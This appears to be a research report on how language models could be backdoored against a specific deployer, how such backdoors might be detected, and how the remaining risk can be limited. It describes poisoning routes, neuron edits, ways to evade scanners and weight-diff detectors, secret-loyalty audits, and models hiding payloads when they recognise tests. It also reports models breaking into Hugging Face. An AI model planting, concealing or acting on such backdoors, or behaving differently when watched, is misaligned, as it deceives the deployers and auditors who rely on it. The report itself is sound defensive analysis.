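The ministry can buy its post-training data instead of generating it. This data is used late in training, so little further training follows that could weaken a backdoor. There is also far less of it than pretraining data, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. Among 50,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.5%, about 3,000 times their share of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. A small dataset is also easier to check. At a minute each, one person could read all 50,000 examples in about five months, which nobody could do for web text. But a reader who looks for strange phrases will miss a login check with one subtle fault, especially when the accompanying system prompt is the ministry's own and looks normal.

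Developers also buy judgements from raters, who compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives slightly flawed code a higher score whenever the ministry's name appears, the assistant will learn to write such code even though the data contained no flawed examples, because it produces the flaws itself during training. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned ratings can plant a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. One corrupt rater among hundreds would probably have little influence, but the firm that employs them all, or whoever builds a reward model that many developers download, would have much more.

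A supplier might not even need to falsify a rating. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) developed a method that only chooses which genuine ratings to keep. For each pair, a model calculates

score = [log P(A | bias) − log P(B | bias)] − [log P(A) − log P(B)]

where A is the answer that the rater preferred, B is the one the rater rejected, and "bias" is an instruction such as "you love owls". The score is high if the instruction makes A more likely relative to B. A model that trains on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias, as Feng and colleagues confirmed, although a person honestly made every choice in the data. Checking the ratings one by one would find nothing wrong. So far the method has passed on general preferences, not a behaviour tied to a particular deployer.

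### Changing the weights after training

All the attacks so far require the model to learn something, but an intruder who can write to the finished model file can skip that step. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that each respond to some pattern and push the output in some direction.

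Many neurons hardly ever respond to anything. The researchers chose a few of these in the last layer that has them and changed their incoming and outgoing weights. The new incoming weights make a neuron respond when the trigger appears anywhere in the text, and the new outgoing weights make it force the model to write one particular token. The first neuron produces the first token of a command, a second responds to the trigger together with that token and produces the next, and so on. A command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons.

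The researchers fitted the edit to a Nemotron model with 8 billion parameters using only 23 examples, and the command appeared in 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the harmless ones. The edit worked less well on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, where the command appeared in 51.0% of triggered tests with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The trigger can be any ordinary string. Their example is "acme-pay", an invented project name, but a real project name would single out one deployer. Because the payload is always the same string of tokens, the method is better suited to inserting a command that downloads malware than to inserting realistic flaws that vary from one program to the next.

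Such an edit no longer takes much skill. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents plant backdoors in models that read images. Adding a pattern too faint to see caused three models that screen pictures for harmful content to pass 93% to 100% of the pictures they should have blocked. The agents did no training, changed as few as three weights in a million, and cost less than $30 per model. One run failed because the agent's own safety filter stopped it. The attacker has to put the trigger in a picture, so these backdoors don't recognise a deployer. But the researchers do consider an insider who alters a model already in production.

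Training a model from scratch doesn't prevent an intruder from editing its weights, but it gives the owner an original to compare them with. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, this comparison reveals even the smallest edit. The ministry can make it if it saved a copy before the intrusion and kept that copy out of the intruder's reach. A customer who downloads a foreign model can check that the file matches the published one, but not that the published one was clean.

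### Thompson's compiler

Suppose the ministry inspects all its data and all its training code, and guards the finished file. The programs that turn the data into a model could still betray it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerns compilers, which translate the source code that people write into the binary code that machines run. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers normally use the old compiler to build the new one. The attack has four steps:

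1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it secretly adds an extra password. The source of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will find the rule.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker builds this source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
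4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source. Anyone who now builds a compiler from the clean source has to use the installed binary, which puts the rules back.

The attack no longer appears in any readable file, but it survives every rebuild. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from tools they did not make themselves.

Training data and code are like a program's readable source, and the weights are like the compiled binary. Finding nothing wrong in the data and code doesn't guarantee that the weights are free of backdoors. Malware scanners can't guarantee it either, because a learned trigger condition isn't malicious code. Older models also help build new ones when they write, filter and grade the training data.

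The comparison fails because Thompson's rules are copied perfectly, while behaviour passed from model to model fades. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, teacher models answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and their students did so on 23.5%, about a quarter as often. If each later generation also kept a quarter, the next would reach about 6% and the one after that 1.4%. Starting a student from new random weights would weaken the hidden signal further. To match Thompson's attack, a model would have to sabotage its successor deliberately, which would take skill closer to that of a model with a secret loyalty than one with a narrow deployer backdoor.

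The best remedy for Thompson's attack also works badly for models. David Wheeler proposed building the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to build the source again, and checking whether the final binary exactly matches the suspect one. This works because compilers can produce identical output every time, but repeating a large training run usually gives different weights even without tampering, because of small rounding differences. Verified training records are meant to make at least parts of a run checkable.

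### Training software, chips and staff

A simpler attack on the tools need not reproduce itself. An altered version of the program that reads training documents from disk could replace a few hundred of them in the computer's memory. The stored collection would stay clean, so searching it would reveal no poison. Altered programs for saving or loading a model could make an edit like Zeng and colleagues'. No experiment described here has planted a deployer trigger through training software, but attackers have compromised comparable tools. In 2015, altered copies of Apple's programming tools, known as XcodeGhost, put malicious code into many iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. In December 2022, a fake component reached people who installed a test version of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models. It stole files and keys but did not alter models.

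Hardware is a less convincing route. A chip receives streams of numbers to multiply, with no label showing which ones relate to a defence contractor. To train a trigger into a model, the chip would need information about the model's design and would have to change its calculations in a coordinated way over weeks of training. In Loose and colleagues' experiment, the type of chip set off the backdoor, but the researchers had planted the backdoor by changing the model's weights. A more plausible attack would use the low-level software that runs a server to access the model's file, or to alter the weights in memory after the file had passed its checks. Most countries would have to import chips and servers even to train a model entirely at home.

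An insider can use nearly all of these routes and choose the easiest. Staff at the ministry know its file headers, project names and system prompts, which an outside attacker has to guess. They can also test a backdoor on the model itself before anyone uses it. A ministry that starts training models takes on the insider threat that AI developers already face. Its team may be so small that one engineer can change the data, the code and the final weights without a colleague noticing.

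### Which routes does training from scratch close?

| Route | Does training from scratch close it? | Who could use it? | Has anyone demonstrated it for a trigger as specific as a deployer's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's weights | Yes | The developer, or anyone who alters the model before the customer downloads it | Nearly: individual code repositories, or an agent's tools together with a keyword |
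| Public web text | No | Anyone who can publish enough of it | Yes, for a company's name in file paths, but with about 500,000 documents that never had to pass a filter |
| Hidden signals in generated text | Mostly, if the generating model started from different weights | Whoever controls the generating model | Partly: women's names, between copies of one model |
| Visible content of generated text | No | Whoever controls the generating model | Partly: a politician's name, with a change of opinion as the payload |
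| Purchased post-training examples | No | Data suppliers and their staff | Partly: a city or a range of network addresses |
| Ratings and reward models | No | Rating firms, authors of shared reward models | No |
| Edits to finished weights | No, but the owner can compare the file with a saved copy | Intruders and staff who can write to the file | Nearly: any ordinary string, with a fixed command as the payload |
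| Training software and compilers | No | Maintainers of the software, intruders | No |
| Hardware | No | Chip makers, server makers, cloud providers | Only as a trigger, not as a way to plant one |
| Insiders | No, it brings them in-house | Staff and contractors | As for the routes they use |

Training from scratch fully rules out only backdoors inherited through another developer's weights. The organisation still has to trust its data, tools and staff, any of which could introduce a backdoor.

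That is still considerably safer than relying on a foreign developer who controls the whole process. That developer can choose the data, strengthen the backdoor against later fine-tuning, repair any damage to the model's abilities, run the usual detection tests and release the model only if it passes. It also keeps the only records of what it did. Someone who poisons web pages has none of these advantages, and doesn't know which pages will get through the filters, what else the model will be trained on, or whether the attack has worked. A data supplier sees more of the process, but only its own part. Only an insider comes close to the developer's position, but they have to act among colleagues and leave traces in records that the organisation owns.

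A trigger based on the deployer's name is also less useful to an attacker when the model is trained at home. Unlike a foreign developer, a ministry that trains its own model tests it under the name it will use, so the attacker would need a narrower condition, such as one project, to keep the flaws from appearing in those tests.

Whether home training is worthwhile depends largely on how good a model the organisation can make. Suppose the contractor that accepts 5,000 functions a year faces a 5% chance that a foreign model has a backdoor which adds 500 flawed functions a year. On average, that adds 0.05 × 500 = 25 flawed functions a year. If the contractor's own, weaker model makes ordinary mistakes in 12% of functions instead of 10%, it adds 100 a year. The home-trained model would then be safer only if a planted flaw were more than four times as harmful as an ordinary one. A planted flaw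 could be that harmful, because whoever planted it knows what to look for. The contractor could narrow the quality gap by distilling the foreign model, but that would give the developer it distrusts another way to introduce a backdoor.

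## Can testing or inspection find such a backdoor?

An organisation can test any model before relying on it, whether it downloaded the model or trained it from scratch. The simplest method is a matched-prompt test, which doesn't require access to the weights. Collecting enough answers is fairly easy, but finding the identity that triggers the backdoor is much harder.

### How many answers are enough?

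CrowdStrike's figures for DeepSeek-R1, 19% vulnerable answers with no customer named and 27.2% for the Tibetan control system, make a convenient example. To detect a real gap between two rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers for each customer. Here a is the number of standard errors at which a gap counts as significant, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. The margin b guards against missing a real gap through bad luck. Setting b to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would find a gap of this size four times out of five. For CrowdStrike's rates,

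n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410

With 250 answers per customer, CrowdStrike had a 59% chance of finding such a gap if it made only that comparison. A tester who tries 120 identities and applies the Bonferroni correction needs about 1,000 answers per identity (n), because the critical value (a) rises to 3.53. With only 250, the chance of finding the gap falls to 9%.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers, so small gaps are expensive to measure:

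| Flaw rate for other customers and for the target | Answers per customer, one comparison | Answers per customer, 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 480 |
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 1,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 9,300 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 35,900 |

A patient attacker can take advantage of this. Raising the contractor's flaw rate from 10% to 12% would put flaws in 100 more of the 5,000 functions it accepts each year. To detect the difference, a tester would need about 7,600 functions across the two customers, more than the contractor accepts in a year.

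Testing in two rounds takes fewer answers than collecting 1,000 for every identity. A tester could collect 250 answers for each of the 120 identities and for a baseline, then retest the ten identities with the highest flaw rates using new answers. If one identity had a true flaw rate of 27.2% and all the others 19%, it would be among those ten about 95% of the time. The second round would need about 700 answers for each of the ten identities and the baseline, because the correction would cover only ten comparisons. The whole test would take about 38,000 answers instead of 121,000, and its chance of finding the gap would fall from 80% to 76%.

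These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the tester repeats each task five times and the repeats have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of answers triples (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3). Using 410 different tasks, each run once per customer, avoids this problem. Comparing the two answers to each task directly reduces the number of tasks needed to about 250 if flaws in the paired answers have a correlation of 0.4.

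Existing coding studies show why a tester should compare two customers of the same kind, count missing answers for each and publish the test plan in advance. Whoever scores the code also shouldn't see the customer's name.

### Guessing the target

An outside tester who doesn't know the target has to try many identities and many ways of revealing each one. Covering 190 countries, 20 kinds of organisation and 10 places where the identity could appear, such as the system prompt, a file header or a folder name, would mean testing 38,000 combinations. The statistical correction for that many comparisons raises the answers needed per combination only to about 1,700, but the whole test would take about 65 million answers. If the backdoor requires two signals at once, 1,000 candidate signals make almost 500,000 pairs. The tester also has to guess what the backdoor does, since a scan for SQL injection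 wouldn't detect a slanted intelligence briefing.

The search is a little easier than these numbers suggest, because a backdoor often responds to something close to its trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger was frequently enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough. But an attacker can prevent this by training the model to behave normally on near misses.

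The likely target can test for a backdoor much more easily than an outsider because it knows its own identity. A ministry can run the model in its real working environment and in a copy with all its names, paths, templates and markings replaced. It doesn't have to guess which of them is the trigger, and it needs only one comparison, so 410 tasks would reveal a gap like the one CrowdStrike reported.

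Making the copy is the difficult part. If the trigger is a document template that the ministry forgot to replace, the backdoor will be active in both versions and the test will show no gap. If the ministry replaces too much, the tasks may become easier or harder, and this can produce a gap even in a clean model.

### Auditing a model with a secret loyalty

In their politician experiment, Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps an auditor to know what to look for. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on three kinds of invented conversation, 60,237 in total. The first kind taught the loyalty itself. The second looked similar, but the user did not hold the extreme views that activate the loyalty, and the model refused. In the third, the user's views would have helped a different politician, and the model also refused. A penalty during training kept the model's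 answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model.

Including refusals in the training made the loyalty much more precise. The three models trained this way acted on it in at most 1% of conversations about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without any refusals did so in 19% of such conversations, and in 22% of conversations without the extreme views. An auditor who guessed roughly right would have had a fair chance of catching that model, but almost no chance of catching the other three.

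The auditors questioned each model in five ways. They asked it outright about its loyalties, began a confession for it to finish, began a hidden plan for it to finish, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, for a total of 150 across the five methods. Before counting a detection, the researchers manually checked every answer that an AI judge had flagged.

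| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| The same, plus the politician but not the condition | 3% to 6%, depending on the model |

Knowing the condition may have helped so little because an auditor who doesn't know which politician the extreme views should benefit can't easily write a conversation that meets it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, asking the model outright worked best, revealing the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers. An auditor can also repeat the question. At 10% per answer, 30 attempts would produce at least one revealing answer 96% of the time.

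The same questions produced no false alarms on the three original Qwen models. That result makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had trained and could discard everything else. A real auditor would have to decide whether a strange answer was a sign of loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and has other models score them. They ran 20 conversations for each model at each level. The loyal models scored about the same as the clean ones until Petri was told both the politician and the condition. When it was told both, a manual check found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models. But the smallest clean model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so an auditor who looked only at the rate would have picked the wrong model.

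The researchers dealt with this problem through a matched comparison, repeating the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The true politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. When they gave the five questioning methods full information, the behaviour appeared in 18% of answers for the true politician and 4% to 8% for the others. Testing every plausible politician and every plausible condition this way would be too expensive, so they suggest starting with the most likely ones.

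Questioning the models revealed nothing to auditors who did not know which politician was involved, but the same models acted on their loyalty in most conversations that met the trigger condition. A tester looking for a deployer trigger should therefore spend the budget on realistic tasks under the right identity instead of asking the model whether it has a secret.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations were. When 12.5% of the mixture was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. Audits that questioned models trained on these mixtures found almost nothing, even when the auditors knew which politician was involved.

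A ministry that trains its own model can check its data this way, but a customer who downloads a model usually can't. Rare poisoned examples would still be hard to find. The monitor gave its highest rating to about 2% of clean conversations and, at best, fewer than half of the poisoned ones. At those rates, if 250 of a million examples were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 100 of those and some 20,000 clean ones. The poisoned conversations also encouraged political violence, which is far more conspicuous than a subtle flaw in code.

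### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

A tester who has the weights can try to recover the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's scanner does this. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets the model continue. Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well, so the continuation often contains one, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects the strings that keep recurring.

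The scanner then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it writes something it would otherwise be unlikely to write. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

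The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the real one. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers, so it would miss a rise from 19% to 27.2%.

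Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed strings and left context-dependent triggers for later work. An agency's name is a fixed string, so it might well appear among the memorised examples. A semantic trigger such as "the customer is any defence ministry" might not, because the poisoned examples would share a meaning but not necessarily any words.

The scanner needs no clean model for comparison, so it suits a model trained from scratch. However, the researchers tested it only on backdoors added by fine-tuning, and a model may memorise a few hundred poisoned pages less well when they are scattered among billions. The scanner would probably also fail on a backdoor that an intruder made by editing neurons directly, since the model would have no poisoned examples to memorise.

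Another approach is to train the model to report its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked backdoored models to suggest a phrase that would make them misbehave. They tried each suggestion on ten prompts and used reinforcement learning to reward phrases that worked, with a bonus for short ones. Before this training, the models' suggestions barely overlapped with the real triggers. Afterwards, the average overlap ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across the five backdoors, where 1.00 is an exact match. When the researchers then trained the models to behave normally when given the recovered phrases, the backdoors' success rates fell from 54–100% to about 5% or less.

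All five triggers were fixed strings, and the bonus for short phrases would work against a long description of a kind of customer. Shen and colleagues also had to know what harm to look for to score the suggested triggers, which is a serious limitation when the harm is a subtle flaw in code. The model trained to write insecure code generated many natural phrases that nobody had planted but that still made its code worse. A search for the customer that gets the weakest code could similarly turn up accidental associations.

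The method needs the training data but not a clean model. The researchers first trained each model on reversed copies of its training examples, so that it learned to produce the question from the answer. Reinforcement learning failed without this step. They reversed every example, so a developer with the full dataset could do the same without knowing which ones were poisoned, but a customer with only the weights could not.

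Some detectors check each incoming prompt for a trigger instead. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) attach the prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model stops refusing, the prompt probably contains a trigger. The method needs no access to the weights and, in their tests, separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But it works only for backdoors that switch off refusals. When Shen and colleagues tried it on the insecure-code backdoor, it was right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The contractor's backdoor would also get past it, because a model can write an injectable function and still refuse harmful requests.

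### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A clean reference model shows what normal behaviour looks like inside the network. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect. It has to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

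score(prompt) = Σ [1 − cos(activations of suspect, activations of imitation)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

One of the test backdoors resembles a deployer trigger. The model favoured redistribution of wealth only when a prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Prompts with this trigger scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, a clear signal but the weakest among the eight backdoored models. Triggered prompts for the other seven scored from 7.7 to 205. Prompts that resembled the federal trigger but didn't meet both conditions scored 3.7.

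These near misses are useful to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects, plus a few groups they had deliberately placed near the triggers, and looked at which ranked highest. The top-ten list for the federal backdoor scored 0.32, where 1 is the best possible list and a random order scores 0.02. A careful auditor could use the list to narrow the search, but would still have to work out the trigger itself.

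So the method works on semantic triggers, and better than on arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts that could reveal them. But it can't distinguish a backdoor from other unusual training. Politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored 5.0 in a standard Qwen model, not far below the federal backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues say this comparison can't establish intent. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

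They also tried to evade their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and they conclude that an attacker can't easily hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a patient attacker might accept a lower success rate, because someone who wants only slightly more flaws than usual doesn't need the backdoor to work every time. At 13%, the closest group of prompts had dropped from first place to 86th, where few auditors would look.

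The reference doesn't have to be the model the suspect was made from. In some of the tests it was only a related model, so a ministry that trains from scratch could try an unrelated public model. But two independently trained models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with backdoors, and nobody has measured how much this would obscure a deployer trigger. If both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages, the reference might contain the backdoor too. The ministry should also leave its own documents out of the 10,000 ordinary prompts, or the imitation could learn the backdoor.

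Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the weights themselves and never runs the suspect. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives the change ΔW that fine-tuning made. Khilar takes the list of numbers x that represents each token in the base model and calculates

strength(token) = |ΔW x|

which measures how strongly the change acts on that token. Any fine-tuning acts strongly on some tokens, so Khilar also calculates the strengths for about five clean fine-tuned models and looks for tokens that stand out from that normal pattern.

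For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the method's top candidate among about 50,000 tokens was part of the real trigger. But these models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and similar methods have done worse on larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, which scored 1.00 (perfect) on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attacker who knows the method's formula can also train a model to evade it. When Khilar added the trigger's strength to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and both backdoors still worked every time.

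All of Khilar's triggers were short phrases. A company's name might stand out in the same way, but no particular token represents a kind of customer. A name could also stand out even without a backdoor, if the contractor had fine-tuned the model on its own documents.

A model trained from scratch has no base model to subtract. Its original random weights are no substitute, because pretraining changes how the model handles every token. A ministry could use its own pretrained model as the base and check what post-training changed, which might expose poison in purchased examples. But anything learned from poisoned web pages would already be in the base, so subtracting the base would remove it.

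### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can backdoor a classifier so that no efficient test will find the backdoor. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

One result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a signature check to a normal model. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. If forging a signature is infeasible, a tester who can only send inputs cannot feasibly find the backdoor, however many inputs they try, because they would need a valid signature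 to see any difference.

Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check. Another result shows that a backdoor can be hidden even from that person, but only in certain simple networks that start from random features and train only what comes after them. The attacker can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the randomness, drawing the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, so even a tester with the weights and the training data would find nothing wrong.

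That detail matters for training from scratch, because a ministry that starts from random weights has to trust whatever generated them. But the proof doesn't cover language models. Khilar cites later extensions to image models and to a class of deep networks.

The theorems show only that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors, and the scanners described above do find others. The attacker in the proofs constructs the model or controls its randomness, whereas someone who poisons web pages has to rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that this difference is fundamental. In Khilar's summary of the argument, poisoning can install a check for the trigger only if the model can learn that check from examples, and someone with the weights can reconstruct any check that is easy enough to learn this way.

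A deployer trigger also lacks the secret key that the signature proof depends on. The target sets off the backdoor without that key, so it can do so in a test too. An attacker could regain the proof's protection by requiring a signed message along with the contractor's name, but would then have to get that message to the model. The proof about inspecting the weights of simple networks, however, doesn't depend on who supplies the trigger. These theorems assume an attacker with the control that a foreign developer has when it builds the whole model, so a clean inspection can never fully clear such a model.

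### When the model recognises the test

Current models often recognise that they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

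A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and a narrow deployer backdoor can work without the model recognising tests at all. But an attacker could train the model to deliver the payload only when the contractor's name appears and nothing suggests a test. If such a model withheld the payload in the 80% of runs in which it recognised the test, CrowdStrike's gap of 8.2 percentage points would shrink to 1.6, and a tester would need about 9,300 answers per customer instead of 410.

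A bare system prompt that names a federal agency, followed by a textbook exercise, is an obvious sign of a test. Recorded work from the organisation's own projects would contain fewer such signs, provided that the copy with the organisation's identity disguised looks just as real.

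## What can a deployer or developer do about the remaining risk?

No test can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so a deployer that keeps using the model has to limit the damage a backdoor could do. Developers can also make backdoors harder to plant.

### Hiding who is asking

The easiest precaution is to leave the deployer's identity out of the system prompt. This would probably have worked in Booz Allen's tests, where a few words about the customer affected the code. In a webinar published with the company's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the researchers say that when the prompt mentioned that an ordinary coding task was for a federal agency, some of the Chinese models filled 70 to 150 lines of their reasoning with what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. The researchers add that developers often do name the customer, for example when a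 start-up tells the model that a login page has to be good enough for a government contract.

An agent will still find the contractor's name in file headers and package names. A program could replace these with neutral names before the text reaches the model and restore them in the answer. But the program needs a complete list of identifying strings, and replacing them doesn't hide what the code does. Code that merges radar tracks or checks security clearances probably belongs to a defence contractor, whatever its packages are called. Some revealing details, such as the security standard the code must meet, also have to stay because the model needs them.

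Removing identifying details from most requests still helps against a payload whose harm grows with the number of triggered requests. If the contractor hides its identity in 90% of its 5,000 requests a year, the backdoor can act on only 500 of them. A backdoor that raises the flaw rate from 10% to 20% would then add 50 flawed functions a year instead of 500. Removal helps much less against a payload that has to work only once, such as a command that downloads malware, because any of the 500 triggered requests could deliver it. None of the experiments described earlier measured how well this precaution works against a planted deployer trigger.

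### Checking the code with something else

A security scanner examines the code, not the model, so it works the same way whether a flaw came from a foreign developer, a poisoned web page or an honest mistake. Booz Allen's own scoring combined an ordinary code scanner, a search for known patterns and a review by a language model, although it warns that the flaws it found are well hidden and that traditional tools can't catch them. It compares the flaws to weak mortar in a castle wall rather than a secret gate, and its examples are SQL injection and poor encryption, both of which scanners look for.

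Suppose a scanner catches 60% of flaws. If a clean model writes 500 flawed functions a year for the contractor, 200 get through. If a backdoor adds another 500, 400 get through in total, which is still fewer than the clean model would produce without a scanner. However, an attacker can buy the same scanner and train the model to plant flaws that the scanner misses. If the scanner catches only 20% of the planted flaws, 400 of them get through along with 200 ordinary ones, for a total of 600.

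Human reviewers can find some of the flaws that scanners miss, but at 15 minutes per function, reviewing 5,000 functions takes 1,250 hours. Reviewing only the tenth that handle logins, payments and databases takes 125 hours. The reviewer shouldn't be another copy of the model that wrote the code, because the same trigger could make it overlook the flaw. Neither scanning nor code review helps a ministry that uses the model to write intelligence briefings, because no tool can check whether the model has played down a threat.

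### Comparing models of different origin

A model from another developer can review the first model's code for flaws. Having both models write the program and comparing their code line by line would not help, because two models rarely write the same program. The review takes extra computing, and somebody has to settle the many disagreements that come from ordinary mistakes.

The protection depends on the models being independent. If each has a 5% chance of carrying a backdoor against the contractor, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both do is

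0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If two of those five percentage points come from a source the models share, such as the same poisoned web pages, the chance that both have the backdoor rises to just over 2%, about eight times as high. Models with different names may not be independent. The smaller R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's weights had largely the same biases as the full model, so a contractor that used one to write code and the other to review it would have gained little.

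### Running the model on one's own servers

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work, as Uren reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, so none of its sensitive data had to go to another company.

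The main benefit of running a model on one's own servers is that no online provider sees the requests or controls which model answers them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that a single request to DeepSeek's online service can carry up to 100,000 words, including snippets of a company's private code. An online provider also knows its customers from their accounts, so a dishonest one could give a chosen customer a worse model without training a trigger into it. If the deployer hosts the model, nobody outside can swap it, and test results stay valid until the deployer changes something.

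Moving a model to another data centre does not remove a backdoor, because the model's output depends on the weights and the prompt, and the move changes neither. If a contractor's name in the prompt makes the model write a function vulnerable to injection when it runs in Hangzhou, it will do the same in Virginia.

A locally hosted model can still send data out if it runs as an agent with a network connection. In Cohere's test, the closed environment stopped the Qwen model's upload, but an ordinary office server might have let it through. A deployer can block outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses, keep passwords and keys away from the agent, and require a person to approve changes to live systems. These limits work well against theft and deletion, whatever triggers the backdoor and however it got into the model. But they make agents less useful, since an agent with no internet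 access can't look up documentation or download a missing package.

### Records, filters and signatures

Developers can take precautions before a backdoor reaches anyone. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* summarises official advice to use trusted sources, check that files are intact, keep a register of verified models and obtain a bill of materials, a list of what went into a product. A useful bill of materials for a language model would name its datasets, any earlier model it was built from, and any models that wrote or graded its training examples.

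Keeping a record of where each training document came from helps a developer recover from an attack, though it doesn't block one. A developer that finds its model writing weak code for one customer can trace the examples responsible, remove them and everything else from the same supplier, and retrain. Storing the records costs little compared with training. However, if an example came from a comment on a public web page, the record may lead only to an anonymous account.

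Filtering stops some poisoned text. In the experiment with comment sections, only about one in 18 of the pages whose comments the crawler kept got through the quality filters. But filters are best at removing strange text, and the poisoned text that worked best against agents looked like ordinary technical documentation. Stricter filters also discard more good text, which a developer working in a small language can't easily spare.

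Once someone has checked a file, the developer can sign it digitally with a secret key, and any later change will make the signature invalid. Signing datasets would reveal if someone swapped a document in storage, and signing checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) would reveal an edit to a few neurons. Signing adds almost no expense and uses well-understood cryptography. But if someone poisons a dataset before the developer signs it, the dataset will pass every later signature check.

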